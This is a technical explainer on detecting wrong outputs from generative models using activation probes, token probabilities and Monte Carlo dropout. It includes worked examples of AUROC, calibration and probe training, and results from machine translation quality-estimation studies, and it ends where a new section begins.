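# Detecting errors in generative models from activations, token confidence and Monte Carlo dropout

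## What a detector can read and how it is scored

Error detection for generative models means flagging outputs that are probably wrong. A generative model is a neural network that produces something new from its input. For example, a large language model answers a question, a translation system translates a sentence, and a diffusion model turns a caption into a picture. Wrong outputs often look no different from correct ones. When asked where a minor politician was born, a language model that lacks the information may well name a town anyway, as fluently as when it is right. Researchers call a fluent but false or unsupported output a hallucination, and some use the word for any wrong answer.

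People who ask a model a question usually cannot check the answer themselves. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods that need no outside source because they measure signals from the model itself. Such signals include the model's activations, which are the numbers its layers compute on the way to an output, and its token confidence, which is any score built from the probabilities it gives the words it writes. Another is how much the output changes under Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. What each signal can reveal depends on where it arises in the process that produces a word.

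### From layers to probabilities

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. To write each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary given the text so far, then picks one and adds it to the text. A reply of thirty tokens therefore comes from thirty probability distributions. Kang and colleagues point out that older methods for measuring uncertainty do not carry over directly to language models, because they assume a classifier with a single distribution over a fixed set of labels.

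Within one step, the network represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it up through a stack of layers. Every layer adds two things to the vector: an attention update, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward update, which reworks the vector at its own position. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule as

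new hidden state = old hidden state + attention update + feed-forward update.

The hidden state is the activation of that token at that layer. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final hidden state into a score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and they can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total:

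p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and the only candidate tokens are Canberra, with a logit of 2, Sydney, with 1, and Melbourne, with 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Softmax uses only the logits, not whether an answer is correct, so swapping the logits of Canberra and Sydney would give Sydney the probability of 0.665.

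The probability of a whole reply is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks as the reply gets longer. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35 and twenty give 0.12, even though the individual tokens are equally probable. Many studies therefore use the geometric mean, which is 0.9 in both cases.

Token confidence is read at the end of the model's computation, after the softmax. Activations can be read earlier, at any layer, usually with a probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict from a hidden state whether the output is wrong. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) stress in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* that a probe leaves the model it reads unchanged. Monte Carlo dropout instead alters the computation, running the same input several times with different units turned off and comparing the outputs. Diffusion models don't produce tokens, but their layers also have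 activations that can be read.

The signals also require different levels of access to the model. Some commercial models return only text, while others also return token probabilities, which are enough for token confidence. Probes and dropout require access to the network itself. Kang and colleagues could therefore test activation-based methods on Llama 3 8B, whose weights are public, but not on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

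All these detectors are post hoc, meaning that they attach to an already trained generator. They work at inference time, when no reference answer exists; researchers use reference answers only to build or test the detector. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "post hoc" more narrowly, for checks on a finished output, as opposed to "online" checks that run while the model is still writing. Hidden states allow both kinds of check, and even a check before the first token, which *HALP* (2026) attempts with models that answer questions about images.

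### Kinds of error, and why uncertainty is something else

An output can be false about the world, such as when a model names Sydney as Australia's capital or cites a court case that never took place. It can also lack support in a source that the user supplied. A summary that adds Marie Curie's birthplace to an article that never mentioned it is unfaithful to the article, even if the birthplace is correct. An output can also be wrong in its reasoning, with steps that contradict one another or a conclusion that does not follow from them, even if the final answer happens to be correct. Kang and colleagues group bad reasoning with unsupported content under "faithfulness", but detecting them requires different evidence, and a detector's success on one kind of error is weak evidence that it will catch the others.

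No signal measures any of these errors directly. Token confidence and dropout measure uncertainty, on the theory that a model is more often wrong where it is less sure. Uncertainty has more than one source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the data. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gives the example "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", which could fairly be answered with "dyslexia" or "anagram". Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) gives the example of a clear question about an obscure fact, where more training data could resolve the uncertainty.

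There is a standard way to tell them apart, at least on paper. Imagine many networks that all fit the training data, and let entropy, measured in bits, stand for how spread out a distribution is. Then

entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the single predictions + disagreement between the networks.

The first term on the right is the aleatoric part and the second is the epistemic part. Suppose two networks are given a question with two possible answers. If both networks put 50% on each answer, their average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one network puts 100% on the first answer and the other puts 100% on the second, the average still has an entropy of 1 bit, but each network's own prediction has zero entropy. The whole bit then comes from disagreement between the networks, so it is epistemic, and either network alone would have looked certain.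 Dropout is appealing because its repeated runs can stand in for the many networks with less computation.

The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty fits language less well than it fits a noisy sensor. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) object to the textbook description of aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible, because a user can clear up an ambiguous question by explaining it, and a variety of good answers is hardly noise.

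Goloburda and colleagues are mainly concerned with detectors that treat uncertainty as error. If a model is asked to name an animal that lives in the desert and spreads its probability evenly over twenty correct answers, each has a probability of 0.05 and looks like a guess. Ambiguous questions produce the opposite failure, because models tend to settle on one reading and answer it with high probability. To measure these effects, the researchers wrote 539 questions in three versions (one right answer, several right answers, too vague to answer) and tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models. They rated each score by how much the remaining answers improve when the most suspect are discarded first, on a scale where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is the best possible order. The plain probability of the reply got 0.580 on questions with one right answer and 0.417 on questions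 with several, and the other 15 scores also did worse on questions with several.

This problem also arises outside purpose-built questions. Staliūnaitė and colleagues estimate that about 16% of the questions in TriviaQA, a standard trivia test set, are ambiguous. Models also make some errors without visible uncertainty. In *HACK* (2025), between 9% and 43% of hallucinations on facts the model had learned came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure. How closely a signal tracks error therefore has to be tested by experiment, which requires a metric.

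### AUROC, and who decides what is wrong

Detectors are usually evaluated by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output is rated more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

For example, a detector might give three wrong outputs the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two right outputs the scores 0.5 and 0.2, where a higher score means the output is more suspect. This makes six pairs of one wrong and one right output.

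| | Right output, 0.5 | Right output, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output, 0.9 | in order | in order |
| Wrong output, 0.6 | in order | in order |
| Wrong output, 0.4 | out of order | in order |

Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A tie counts as half a pair, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) specifies. If the last wrong output had scored 0.5, the AUROC would have been 5.5/6, or 0.92. AUROC needs no threshold, but it does not reflect how common errors are, which becomes a problem when someone has to choose a threshold.

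The table assumes that each output has already been labelled right or wrong. The simplest way to label an output is to compare its text with a reference answer, but this can reject correct answers that are worded differently. Sarfati and colleagues give the example of a model that wrote "the FBI" where the reference was "Federal Bureau of Investigation". Many studies use a looser comparison, ROUGE-L, which scores the words that two texts share in the same order, and they count an answer as right above some cut-off, often 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) collects mistakes that result from this method. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied with a full sentence that named Jane Austen and gave 1813. The reference was just "1813", so only one of the reply's twelve words matched, which gives a score of about 0.15, and the answer was marked wrong. A reply of "23 episodes"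 passes when the reference is "24 episodes", because one of the two words matches.

Such mistakes can change how good a detector appears. In the same study, the model Mistral 7B answered 3,610 questions that people had typed into Google. ROUGE-L scored 7.8% of the answers as correct, but when another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the same answers by their meaning, 39.0% were correct. Perplexity, a token-confidence score that rises as the average token probability falls, had an AUROC of 0.852 against the ROUGE-L labels and 0.584 against the GPT-4o-mini labels.

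*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves that labelling mistakes unrelated to the detector's scores only add noise and at worst pull the AUROC towards 0.5, without favouring any method. But if the labels and the detector share a bias, the evaluation can favour that detector. Length is an obvious example, since long replies have low total probability and also overlap poorly with a short reference. In *The Illusion of Progress*, a detector that only measured the length of Mistral's answers reached an AUROC of 0.934 under the ROUGE-L labels, ahead of every real method in the comparison, but dropped to 0.634 under the model judge.

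Researchers check other labelling methods against human labels, which are slow to collect. Santilli and colleagues had four people label each of 450 answers, and found that model judges agreed with them most closely. In *HALP*, a GPT-4 judge matched the consensus of three experts on 97% of 200 sampled answers. The human check in *The Illusion of Progress* also favours the model judge over ROUGE-L, but it used 200 answers chosen because the two disagreed, so it is better evidence of which to trust when they disagree than of how often either is right. A model judge can still share a bias with a detector, most plainly when the same model is used for both. The judge's instructions also affect the labels. *The Illusion of Progress* counted a refusal to answer as a hallucination, and in one setting Llama 3.1 8B refused 692 of the 3,610 questions. Someone who wants to catch false statements might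 well count those refusals differently.

### Good ranking with bad probabilities

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all five scores in the worked example by ten gives 0.09, 0.06 and 0.04 for the wrong outputs and 0.05 and 0.02 for the right ones, and the AUROC is still 0.83. But the new scores are far too low as probabilities of error, because they average about 5% while three of the five outputs, or 60%, are wrong.

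They lack calibration, the agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. For example, about 30% of outputs with a stated 30% risk of error should turn out wrong. The common measure is expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the outputs into bins by stated probability, takes the gap between the average stated probability and the actual share of errors in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of outputs in its bin. All five shrunken scores fall in the lowest of ten equal bins, where the average stated probability is 0.052 and the actual share of errors is 0.60, a gap of about 0.55.

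A detector can also be well calibrated but unable to rank wrong outputs above correct ones. If 60% of outputs are wrong and the detector gives every output a risk of 0.6, its calibration is perfect, but all the scores are tied, so the AUROC is 0.5. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns of this case and therefore reports both measures. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. One can use some labelled answers to fit a curve that maps raw scores to realistic probabilities, but if the curve preserves the order of the scores, it cannot improve the ranking.

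Comparing real scores by average calibration error alone can hide a large difference in how well they rank answers. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five open models on four sets of questions and measured the token probabilities of the same answers after different preceding text. After the bare question, the average token score was 0.149, which was far too low. After the prompt that had originally produced the answers, it was 0.732, which was too high in all 20 combinations of model and question set. The calibration error barely changed, from 0.309 to 0.308, because the scores had gone from underconfident to overconfident. The AUROC, however, rose from 0.568, little better than chance, to 0.757, which is high enough to be of some use.

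## Token probability and Monte Carlo dropout in machine translation

Researchers tested these signals early on in machine translation, where a reader who does not know the original language cannot tell whether a fluent translation has kept the original meaning. Quality estimation is the task of predicting how good a translation is without a reference translation to compare it with. In 2020 the leading methods were separate neural networks trained on thousands of human ratings, and they did not use the translation system's internals. Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, studied how well quality could be estimated from only the numbers that the translation system itself computes.

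They trained a Transformer, the kind of network that large language models also use, for each of six language pairs. English to German and English to Chinese each had more than 22 million sentence pairs for training, and Romanian to English had 3.9 million. Estonian, Sinhala and Nepali to English each had between 560,000 and 880,000.

The test sentences came from Wikipedia, 1,000 for each language pair. Professional translators rated every translation from 0 to 100. A rating up to 10 meant that the translation was wrong, 30 to 50 that it had major mistakes, 70 to 90 that it closely preserved the meaning, and above 90 that it was perfect. Six people, in two groups of three, rated the translation of each test sentence. If the ratings within a group differed by more than 30 points, a rating from another translator replaced the most divergent one. The researchers then rescaled each person's ratings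 to adjust for harsh and lenient raters, and averaged them.

AUROC requires outputs labelled right or wrong, so it does not apply directly to these ratings, which lie on a scale. Fomicheva and colleagues instead used Pearson correlation, which is 1 when a score rises in a perfect straight line with the rating and 0 when the two have no linear relation.

### Three scores from a single run

The simplest score is the average log-probability of the tokens in the translation, which the study calls TP:

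TP = (1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | earlier tokens, source sentence).

Here T is the number of tokens and yₜ is the token at position t. TP is the logarithm of the geometric mean token probability from the previous section, so a TP of −0.50 corresponds to a geometric mean of 0.61.

TP uses only the probability of the token that the system wrote. The second score, softmax entropy, uses the whole distribution at each position:

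Softmax-Ent = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v),

where v runs over the vocabulary. Suppose the system writes a token with probability 0.5. The other half of the probability might belong to a single rival, or it might be spread evenly over 500 tokens. TP is the same in both cases, but the entropy at that position is 0.69 in the first and 3.80 in the second.

The third score, Sent-Std, is the standard deviation of the token log-probabilities within the sentence:

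Sent-Std = √(mean of the squared log-probabilities − square of their mean).

A two-token translation with probabilities 0.25 and 1 has the same TP as one with 0.5 and 0.5, because both have a geometric mean of 0.5. Their standard deviations are 0.69 and 0. (Looking only at the minimum token probability is another way to stop one doubtful word from disappearing into an average.)

Two translations from Estonian illustrate the problem with averaging. Their TP values were −0.50 and −0.48, which correspond to typical token probabilities of 0.61 and 0.62. Human raters scored them 62 and 1, so TP ranked the bad translation slightly above the usable one. In the bad translation, the probabilities varied sharply from word to word. The system gave very high probabilities to common function words and low ones to the content words, which carry most of the meaning.

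Sent-Std captures this pattern, but the pattern is less reliable than the example suggests. Across all the Estonian test sentences, Sent-Std had a correlation of 0.471 with the ratings, slightly below TP's 0.486. It did better than TP on Sinhala, German and Chinese.

### How Monte Carlo dropout works

All three scores come from one run of one network, and a single network can give a high probability to an answer it has little basis for. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) explains why with a simple classifier. Training fixes the network's function only where there are training examples. Far from them, the function may keep rising, and the softmax then turns the large logit into a probability close to 1. Other functions that fit the training examples equally well could fall there instead, but a single run gives no information about them.

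Their remedy uses dropout, which other researchers had introduced to stop networks from memorising their training data. At each training step, dropout sets randomly chosen units in a layer to zero. If four units hold 2, 1, 3 and 4 and the random mask removes the second, the next layer receives 2, 0, 3 and 4. The next training example gets a new mask, so the network cannot depend on any single unit. After training, engineers normally switch dropout off and rescale the weights to keep the signals to the next layer at about their usual size.

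Monte Carlo dropout keeps the masks on after training. One runs the same input through the network with a fresh random mask, records the output, and repeats this T times. The average of the outputs serves as the prediction and their variance as a measure of uncertainty:

mean = (1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ

variance = (1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ² − mean²,

where ŷₜ is the output of pass t. The method requires no change to training, and the passes can run in parallel. For numerical predictions, Gal and Ghahramani also add a constant to the variance for noise in the data.

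Averaging over random damage to a network may look arbitrary, but Gal and Ghahramani argued that it approximates Bayesian inference. A Bayesian does not settle on one set of weights. Each possible set w gets a probability given the training data, and together these probabilities form the posterior. A prediction then averages over all the possible sets:

p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | data) dw.

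This integral is far too hard to compute for a large network. Variational inference, a standard workaround, replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(w) and adjusts q until it is as close to the posterior as its form allows. For q, Gal and Ghahramani chose the distribution that dropout produces, in which each weight matrix has randomly chosen columns set to zero. Fitting q then means minimising

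−∫ q(w) log p(data | w) dw + KL(q ‖ prior).

The first term is small when the masked networks fit the data well on average. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from the prior, the distribution over weights assumed before seeing any data.

Ordinary dropout training already estimates the first term, using a single random mask per training example. The second term is approximately a penalty on large weights, which engineers commonly add too. Training a network with dropout and this penalty therefore fits q, up to these two approximations. Each masked run after training uses a random draw from q, and the average over runs estimates the integral.

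On this reading, the passes can stand in for the many networks in the previous section, which split total entropy into the average entropy of the single predictions, or expected entropy, and a disagreement term. The disagreement term is also called mutual information, because it measures how much one would learn about the answer by finding out which weights are correct. Two cases with two passes and two possible outputs show how the total divides, in bits:

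| | Passes give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | Both passes give (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged prediction | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Total entropy | 1 | 1 |
| Expected entropy | 0.469 | 1 |
| Mutual information | 0.531 | 0 |

The averaged prediction is the same in both cases, so only the individual passes show that about half of the uncertainty in the first case comes from disagreement between them.

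### Which scores followed the human ratings

Fomicheva and colleagues did not compute mutual information for their translations. They used simpler summaries of 30 dropout passes, with a dropout rate of 0.3, the same as in training. (On their development data, going beyond ten passes brought very little.) For the first two summaries, the system does not translate again. It keeps the finished translation and recomputes its TP under each of N masks:

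D-TP = (1/N) Σₙ TPₙ

D-Var = (1/N) Σₙ TPₙ² − D-TP².

The third, D-Lex-Sim, requires the system to produce a new translation under each mask. It then averages the similarity of all pairs of these translations, measured with Meteor, a score based on matching words. This takes more computation, but the output is easy to interpret. The system translated an Estonian sentence about people fishing Nile perch and kapenta from Lake Tanganyika as "There is a silver thread and candle from Tanzeri." With dropout on, its translations also mentioned a silver bullet and a penny, and one read "The puzzle is being caught in the chicken's gavel and the coffin." When the system correctly translated a sentence about a split between internal and external viewpoints, the dropout versions differed only in details such as "gap" for "split".

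The study also tried attention entropy, which reads the network's internals directly. When a Transformer writes a token, its attention weights determine how much information it takes from each source token. The weights for one target token sum to 1, so one can compute their entropy and average it over the translation:

Att-Ent = −(1/I) Σᵢ Σⱼ αⱼᵢ log αⱼᵢ,

where αⱼᵢ is the weight on source token j when the system writes target token i, and I is the number of target tokens. The idea is that attention scattered over the whole source sentence may indicate a poor translation. Each layer has several sets of attention weights, called heads, so there are many such entropies to choose from.

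The table gives the correlations with human ratings. The sign is reversed for the entropies, Sent-Std and D-Var, because a high value of these should mean a bad translation. The last row is the stronger of two supervised systems in the comparison, which learned from 7,000 rated translations per language pair.

| Score | Estonian–English | Romanian–English | Nepali–English | Sinhala–English | English–Chinese | English–German |
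|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP | 0.486 | 0.647 | 0.482 | 0.399 | 0.257 | 0.208 |
| Softmax-Ent | 0.421 | 0.613 | 0.528 | 0.457 | 0.251 | 0.147 |
| Sent-Std | 0.471 | 0.595 | 0.472 | 0.418 | 0.301 | 0.264 |
| D-TP | 0.642 | 0.693 | 0.558 | 0.460 | 0.321 | 0.259 |
| D-Var | 0.356 | 0.332 | 0.299 | 0.307 | 0.232 | 0.164 |
| D-Lex-Sim | 0.612 | 0.669 | 0.600 | 0.513 | 0.313 | 0.172 |
| Attention entropy, best head | 0.416 | 0.636 | 0.381 | 0.255 | 0.168 | 0.241 |
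| Supervised system | 0.635 | 0.763 | 0.546 | 0.473 | 0.371 | 0.273 |

D-TP beat TP on every language pair. On Estonian the correlation rose from 0.486 to 0.642, so the score accounts for about 41% of the variance in the ratings instead of 24%. The gains on the other five pairs were much smaller, between 0.05 and 0.08. D-TP and D-Lex-Sim came close to the stronger supervised system on several pairs without using any ratings, and D-Lex-Sim had a higher correlation than that system on Nepali and Sinhala. These two pairs have the least training text, and the weaker supervised system, which also had to learn from translated text, did particularly badly on them.

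All the scores correlated weakly with the quality ratings on German, where even the supervised system reached only 0.273. Most of the translations were good, with half of the ratings between 80.7 and 92.7, and this narrow range makes a high correlation harder to reach. The low correlation does not necessarily mean that the scores would miss a seriously wrong translation.

Attention entropy was the weakest group. The 0.416 for Estonian comes from the best single head, which the researchers could identify only by consulting human ratings. Averaging entropy over all heads gave 0.377, and taking the lowest gave 0.329. Different heads do different jobs, so simple combinations mix unrelated information. Scattered attention can also be appropriate, because words in one language often have no single counterpart in another.

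### Why the variance did worse than the mean

Of these scores, D-Var looks the most like a measure of model uncertainty, but it did worse than TP on all six pairs, even though it uses 30 passes and TP needs only one. On German, it reached 0.164 against 0.208 for TP. Fomicheva and colleagues attribute D-Var's weaker results to variance ignoring how probable the translation was.

Suppose three passes give one translation log-probabilities of −2.9, −3.0 and −3.1, and another −0.2, −0.5 and −0.8. The first translation is improbable under every dropout mask, with a typical token probability of about 0.05, but its variance is only 0.007. The second has a typical token probability of about 0.61 and a variance of 0.06. D-Var therefore rates the second as more suspect, while D-TP rates the first as more suspect. Mutual information would have a similar weakness to D-Var, since it is also low when all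 the passes give similar predictions, even if those predictions are uncertain. D-TP is a mean, so it falls both when every pass gives a low probability and when only some do.

An earlier study found D-Var among the best scores for a different task, choosing which machine translations to use as training data. Fomicheva and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that the two tasks differ and that a score that helps with one may not help with the other.

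The comparison between TP and D-TP does not show whether dropout helps for the reason Gal and Ghahramani gave, which is that it reveals where the network lacks training data. A small experiment on this question compared Estonian sentences from the same source as the system's training text with the 500 Wikipedia sentences furthest from that text. The researchers measured distance with the hidden states of the network that reads the source sentence. Average TP barely changed, from −0.440 on the familiar text to −0.445 on the unfamiliar text, while average D-TP fell by a statistically significant amount, from −0.592 to −0.685. As typical token probabilities, TP went from 0.644 to 0.641 and D-TP from 0.553 to 0.504. The experiment did not compare these scores with ratings, so it is evidence that dropout responds to unfamiliar text but only indirect evidence that it finds errors there.

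Two methods other than dropout also improved on TP. In a further test on 400 Estonian sentences, TP had a correlation of 0.482 with the ratings and D-TP had 0.526. Averaging the predictions of an ensemble of four separately trained networks raised the correlation to 0.538 and produced slightly better translations. Choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities, instead of searching for the most probable translation, lowered the average rating of the translations from 59 to 42 but made the probabilities more informative about quality than TP, with a correlation of 0.533.

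Training for too long had the reverse effect. During 60 rounds, translation quality levelled off while its correlation with TP weakened. Once a network predicts most of its training tokens correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by raising their probabilities, which makes the probabilities less informative. Part of dropout's advantage may therefore depend on how long the original network trained.

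### The objection that dropout is not a true posterior

Gal and Ghahramani's derivation shows that dropout training fits an approximation to a posterior, but not how close that approximation is. Several critics think it is too inaccurate to be called an approximation.

One complaint is that the dropout distribution need not narrow as data accumulates, which Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) proved in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A posterior should narrow: someone who starts with no view about a coin should have a standard deviation of about 0.14 on the chance of heads after seeing 5 heads in 10 tosses, and about 0.016 after 500 heads in 1,000. Dropout training, however, minimises the average loss per example. Copying the whole dataset a hundred times leaves that average unchanged, so the best weights and the spread of outputs under random masks also stay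 the same. A Bayesian who counted each copy as a new observation would become much more certain.

Osband and colleagues admit that the case is "somewhat contrived", but its cause is general, because the dropout rate does not depend on the data. They were writing about agents that learn by trial and error, which need to know whether they have tried something once or a thousand times. Dropout with a fixed rate may not distinguish the two. The proof also keeps the penalty on large weights fixed, whereas in Gal and Ghahramani's derivation it should weaken as the dataset grows. Weakening it would change the fitted weights somewhat, but the masks would still remove the same share of units.

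The distribution also has an odd shape. In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) consider a version of dropout that acts on single weights. Each weight either keeps its fitted value or becomes zero, so a model with ten weights has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible versions. They fitted such a model to a problem simple enough to calculate the correct posterior exactly, and that posterior had a single smooth peak. The dropout version consisted of 1,024 isolated points. None of them was the model that had generated the data, so dropout gave that model a probability of zero. Gal and Ghahramani had noted that their distribution has many peaks. Le Folgoc and colleagues reply that the method produces these peaks regardless of the data.

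These arguments matter for error detection only if dropout also gives poor uncertainty estimates in practice, which it does in some small experiments. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, trained networks on points from a known curve, leaving a gap in the middle. They compared dropout with two established Bayesian methods, Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks. Both became less certain inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data, as they should. The spread of dropout's predictions stayed roughly constant everywhere, even where the predictions were badly wrong, whether the networks had 15, 50 or 150 training points. Combining dropout networks that started from different random weights did widen the spread in the gap, but this requires training several networks.

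This result contrasts with Gal and Ghahramani's own test, in which a dropout network extrapolated measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and showed high uncertainty far from the data. Their networks had 1,024 units per layer, while those of Djupskås and colleagues had 32 on the one-dimensional curves, and the data differed too. Dropout also responded to unfamiliar Estonian text in Fomicheva and colleagues' work, where D-TP dropped. Whether dropout signals unfamiliar data seems to depend on the network and the problem, which is a reason to test it in each new setting.

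Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, defend the method against the complaint about data by learning the dropout rate from the data. They agree that the rate has to fall as the dataset grows. Ordinary dropout switches each unit fully on or off, so training has no usable gradient for adjusting the rate. They replace the switch with a number between 0 and 1, usually very close to one end, so that training can adjust the rate along with the weights. One term in the training objective pushes the rate towards 0.5, where the masks are most random. This term is divided by the number of training examples, so it weakens as the dataset grows. An opposing term rewards fitting the data and pushes the rate down.

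They tested this on points scattered around a straight line, with datasets from 10 to 10,000 points. As the datasets grew, the learned rates fell from about 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4, and the epistemic uncertainty shrank, as it should. Osband and colleagues accept that this improves the approximation, but point out that nothing guarantees how fast it improves or how close it comes to exact inference. The reply also does not apply to the translation systems of 2020, which used a fixed rate of 0.3.

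Monte Carlo dropout can be useful even if it doesn't give a true posterior, because a score only has to rank translations roughly by quality to flag bad ones. D-TP ranked them better than TP on all six language pairs. Fomicheva and colleagues mention that dropout can be interpreted as averaging over an ensemble of networks, and their real ensemble of four gave similar results. The Bayesian objection is stronger against D-Var, the score that did badly, because it relies entirely on the spread across dropout runs being meaningful.

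### Later translation systems

The first follow-up, *Beyond Glass-Box Features* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2021), computed the same kinds of score as the original on the same six language pairs, using data from a 2020 quality estimation competition. Token probabilities under dropout correlated best with human ratings on five of the pairs, and plain token probabilities correlated best on the sixth, English to Chinese.

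They then added the scores to a strong supervised system built on a pretrained multilingual language model, and the advantage of dropout mostly disappeared. On Estonian, the system's correlation rose from 0.744 to 0.765 with plain token probabilities and to 0.771 with the dropout version. But the plain version helped more on four of the six language pairs. On Sinhala, for instance, the correlation rose from 0.637 to 0.670 with plain probabilities and to 0.660 with dropout. Someone who already has a good supervised system would gain little from the extra passes.

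Each of the 2020 systems handled a single language pair. Multilingual translation models and then large language models have since taken over much of this work. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds in *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, using the multilingual models mBART-50 and NLLB and the 35-billion-parameter language model Aya23. They examined whether a score could find the particular words that human editors changed or marked as errors, a finer question than Fomicheva and colleagues had asked.

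The reported metric is average precision, which ranks words from most to least suspect and averages the share of real errors down the list. A random order scores the same as the overall share of errors, which was 0.34 for mBART-50, 0.17 for NLLB and 0.05 for Aya23. The dropout scores come from ten passes and use surprisal, the negative log-probability of a token.

| Score | mBART-50 | NLLB | Aya23 |
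|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Surprisal, one pass | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Entropy of the output, one pass | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Surprisal, dropout mean | 0.43 | 0.24 | not tested |
| Surprisal, dropout variance | 0.47 | 0.26 | not tested |
| Attention entropy, average | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

In the 2020 study, the dropout mean clearly beat a single pass, but in the later study it was no better on mBART-50 and only 0.01 better on NLLB. The variance did badly in 2020 but was the best of the later study's scores that need no human labels. On mBART-50, however, it beat the entropy from a single pass by only 0.01. The two studies differ in their systems, languages and number of passes, and in whether they score whole sentences or words, so the reversal has no single obvious cause. Attention entropy did poorly in both studies, and on Aya23 it was no better than a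 random order.

Human editors disagree about what counts as an error, which limits how well any score can detect errors. For the NLLB translations, Sarti and colleagues had edits from six professionals per language. When they measured each editor's changes against those of the others, the average precision was 0.28, only slightly above the dropout variance's 0.26. The best supervised system reached 0.33. As the researchers counted more editors, the dropout variance also more closely matched the number who had changed a word. Dropout variance is supposed to measure what the network has not learned, but here it also reflected disagreement among people, which is closer to aleatoric uncertainty.

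The comparison has no dropout results for Aya23, its only large language model. Aya23's layers contain no dropout, and Sarti and colleagues add that the repeated passes would have taken too much computation on a model of that size. The improvement that Fomicheva and colleagues found in 2020 therefore has partial support on later translation models, but this comparison did not test it on a large language model.

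## Activation probes against token probability on short questions

A language model computes its token probabilities from its final hidden state, so that state contains all the information in those probabilities, and perhaps more. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a small model's sampled answers to a maths question were all the same wrong result. This agreement made the model look certain, but its hidden state lay near a direction associated with uncertainty.

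A hidden state holds more information than token probabilities, but that doesn't guarantee that a probe will detect errors better. Token probabilities can be used as they are, whereas a probe needs labelled examples to learn which combinations of the hidden state's thousands of numbers go with errors. A probe also usually reads the state at a single token, while token confidence can cover a whole reply. We can only find out which works better by experiment, and two studies of short trivia questions reached opposite conclusions.

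### How to train a probe

To train a probe, a researcher first has the model answer questions with known answers, and labels each reply 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. For each reply, the researcher also saves the model's hidden state at one layer and one token, such as the last token of the reply. In many models with about 7 billion parameters, this state has 4,096 numbers.

The usual probe is a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, write this as a formula that, with the usual constant b added, becomes

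p(wrong) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here h is the hidden state and w is the list of weights. Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, (0.5, −1, 2), and the probe had weights (1, 0.5, 0.8) and a constant of −1. The weighted sum is 0.5 − 0.5 + 1.6 = 1.6, adding the constant gives 0.6, and σ(0.6) is 0.646. The probe therefore estimates a 64.6% chance that the answer is wrong.

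Training chooses w and b to minimise the average over all labelled answers of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where y is the label and p is the probe's output. If the answer in the example was indeed wrong, it contributes 0.44 to the average. If it was right, it contributes 1.04, so training pushes the weights towards a lower output for states like this one. Researchers normally add a penalty on large weights. A probe on 4,096 numbers has 4,097 values to fit, and with only a few hundred examples it could match the training labels perfectly by picking up accidents of the sample.

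The best layer to probe varies by model, so researchers commonly train one probe per layer and choose among them on a separate validation set. They then measure AUROC on questions used for neither training nor selection.

The weights also define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far along that direction a state lies. If a probe works, the states for wrong answers tend to lie further along that direction than the states for right ones.

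### True and false sentences

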